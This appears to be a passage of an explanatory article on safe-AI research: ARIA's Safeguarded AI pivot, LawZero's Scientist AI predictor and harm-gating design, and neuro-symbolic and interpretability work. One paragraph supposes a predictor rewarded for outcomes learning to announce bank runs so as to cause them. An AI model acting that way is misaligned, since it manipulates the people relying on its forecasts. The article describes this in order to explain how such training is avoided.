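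Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since 2024 but has changed its plans. The original programme included specialised AI systems and a general-purpose workflow for using them safely. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that leading models had improved so quickly that it made more sense to build better tools for them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the call for the general-purpose workflow as cancelled. Ammann says ARIA moved £18 million into tools. She adds that countries are now less likely to agree soon to make powerful AI pass such checks before anyone uses it.

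The programme is now concentrating on mathematical tools and applications, beginning with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a processor's manual already contains most of what the world model needs. But the programme is thereby postponing the hardest part of the original idea, a world model good enough for a general-purpose AI.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid giving AI any goals. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in three stages.

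The first stage prepares the data by turning ordinary text into records that someone made a claim. Only things like measurements and proofs count as facts. If a company advertises that its new drug works, the data would contain "the company wrote that the drug works", and the system would treat "the drug works" as a separate statement whose truth is unknown.

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of such statements from the data. In the drug example, suppose 10% of new drugs work, and that companies advertise 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. Given the advertisement, the probability that the drug works is

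0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 1/7

or about 14%. Now an independent trial reports success, which happens for 80% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones. The probability rises to about 73%. A network trained to imitate text might simply have repeated the advertisement.

For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might matter, such as "the company paid for the trial". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the answer depends partly on these estimates. A reader can inspect the statements, much like the nodes of a Bayesian network, but cannot see how the Predictor arrived at each probability.

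In the last stage, the Predictor estimates how much an answer would raise the risk of some specified harm, and ordinary code withholds the answer if the increase is too large. LawZero wants to use the same check to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

The safety argument depends mostly on how the Predictor learns. If developers rewarded it whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to announce bank runs, because the announcement might cause one. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it only on a fixed set of past data and never select it for the effects of its answers. They then prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

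P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple, so the strength of the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards harm. The case for C is weaker, because goal-directed reasoning might happen to help a network predict well, and training could then favour it without anyone rewarding harm. They recognise that such accidental links are possible, and their proof assumes that these links stay limited. Nobody has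 measured C or R for a real system.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. Even an honest Predictor will underestimate a danger if the data contain too little about it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't give a finished method.

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the design's assumptions. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products are due in 2027.

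### Hybrids with results

Smaller projects already combine large pretrained models with symbolic programs. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, asked whether such a model could supply the concepts for a program without any further training. They compared this approach with the usual kind of neuro-symbolic system, whose networks learn from the correct final answers:

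| Task | More accurate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | Trained networks | 11 |
| Work out a handwritten sum | Trained networks | 25 |
| Name a plant from its leaf | Trained networks | 31 |
| Work out how people in a story are related | Pretrained model | 39 |
| Answer questions about objects in a picture | Pretrained model | 15 |

The trained networks won three of the five comparisons, but often by reaching the right answers from the wrong concepts. Stein and colleagues looked at questions that only the trained networks had answered correctly, and found that the networks had identified the right concepts in none of the family stories, 16% of the leaves and 14% of the pictures. In one story, the trained system invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to lead to the right answer. The pretrained model had read the story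 correctly, but the program's rules could not derive an answer from it.

Such a model is less prone to reasoning shortcuts because it learned what "serrated" means from a vast range of material, rather than from training to make one program name plants correctly. Its accuracy also fell less when images were slightly blurred or grainy. On the handwritten sums, a little added noise lowered the accuracy of the trained networks by 21 percentage points and that of the pretrained model by 6. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current models would probably recognise more of the concepts. But they can still be wrong, and a user cannot see why a model labelled a leaf serrated.

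Pretrained models can also help ILP with two of its oldest problems, finding facts in raw data and limiting the search for rules. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model takes a few pictures and outputs facts about them and some candidate rules. The system keeps only the form of each candidate. For example, it reduces "dogs are blue" to "some kind of thing has some property". The ILP program Metagol then searches for a rule of that form that fits the examples. If it finds none, the model rechecks its facts one at a time.

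They tested this on pictures of coloured shapes, using training examples with misleading patterns that were absent from the test. A small model, Qwen-7B, classified 51.6% of the test pictures correctly by itself and 81.9% with Metagol. When the model went through similar steps but wrote the final rule itself, it scored only 35.9%, so the symbolic search improved accuracy. A specialised neuro-symbolic system scored 97.4% with pretraining for the task, but 68.2% without it.

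In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) applied Popper to a simulated robot that builds towers from blocks. The system learned which material belongs at each level, then what counts as a tower, and finally where towers may stand, using each set of rules to learn the next. One rule, in words, is "a stone block goes on level 1". The definition of a tower refers to itself, so once the researchers supplied the material for the extra level, it also covered towers taller than any in the demonstrations.

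The rules were completely correct after 243 demonstrations, or 77 hand-picked ones. Learning and planning took a few seconds on one processor. These results are good evidence that ILP can learn short, reusable instructions for a robot. But the researchers supplied the predicates, the order of the lessons and the limits on the search, and the robot received exact facts about the blocks instead of camera images. A language model might supply some of this, though the researchers did not test one.

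*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes putting readable steps inside the language model's computation. The model would have to pass through checkpoints that hold named concepts, with ordinary neural computation between them. In a customer-service system, one checkpoint might hold the amount of a refund. An auditor could change $500 to $50 before the system paid, and all later steps would use the corrected figure. Editing a model's written reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because the model may ignore what it wrote.

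Yang asks for only a few readable checkpoints, which would leave the rest of the network unconstrained. Neural networks represent far more concepts than they have units by letting the patterns for different concepts overlap slightly, and giving every unit a single meaning would lose most of that capacity. The paper contains no experiments and leaves three problems unsolved: building a vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose model, connecting it to the network, and deciding which knowledge should be symbolic. Refund amounts are an easy first case because anyone can tell whether $500 is the right figure. A checkpoint labelled "the customer is telling the truth" would be just as easy to read but much harder to verify.
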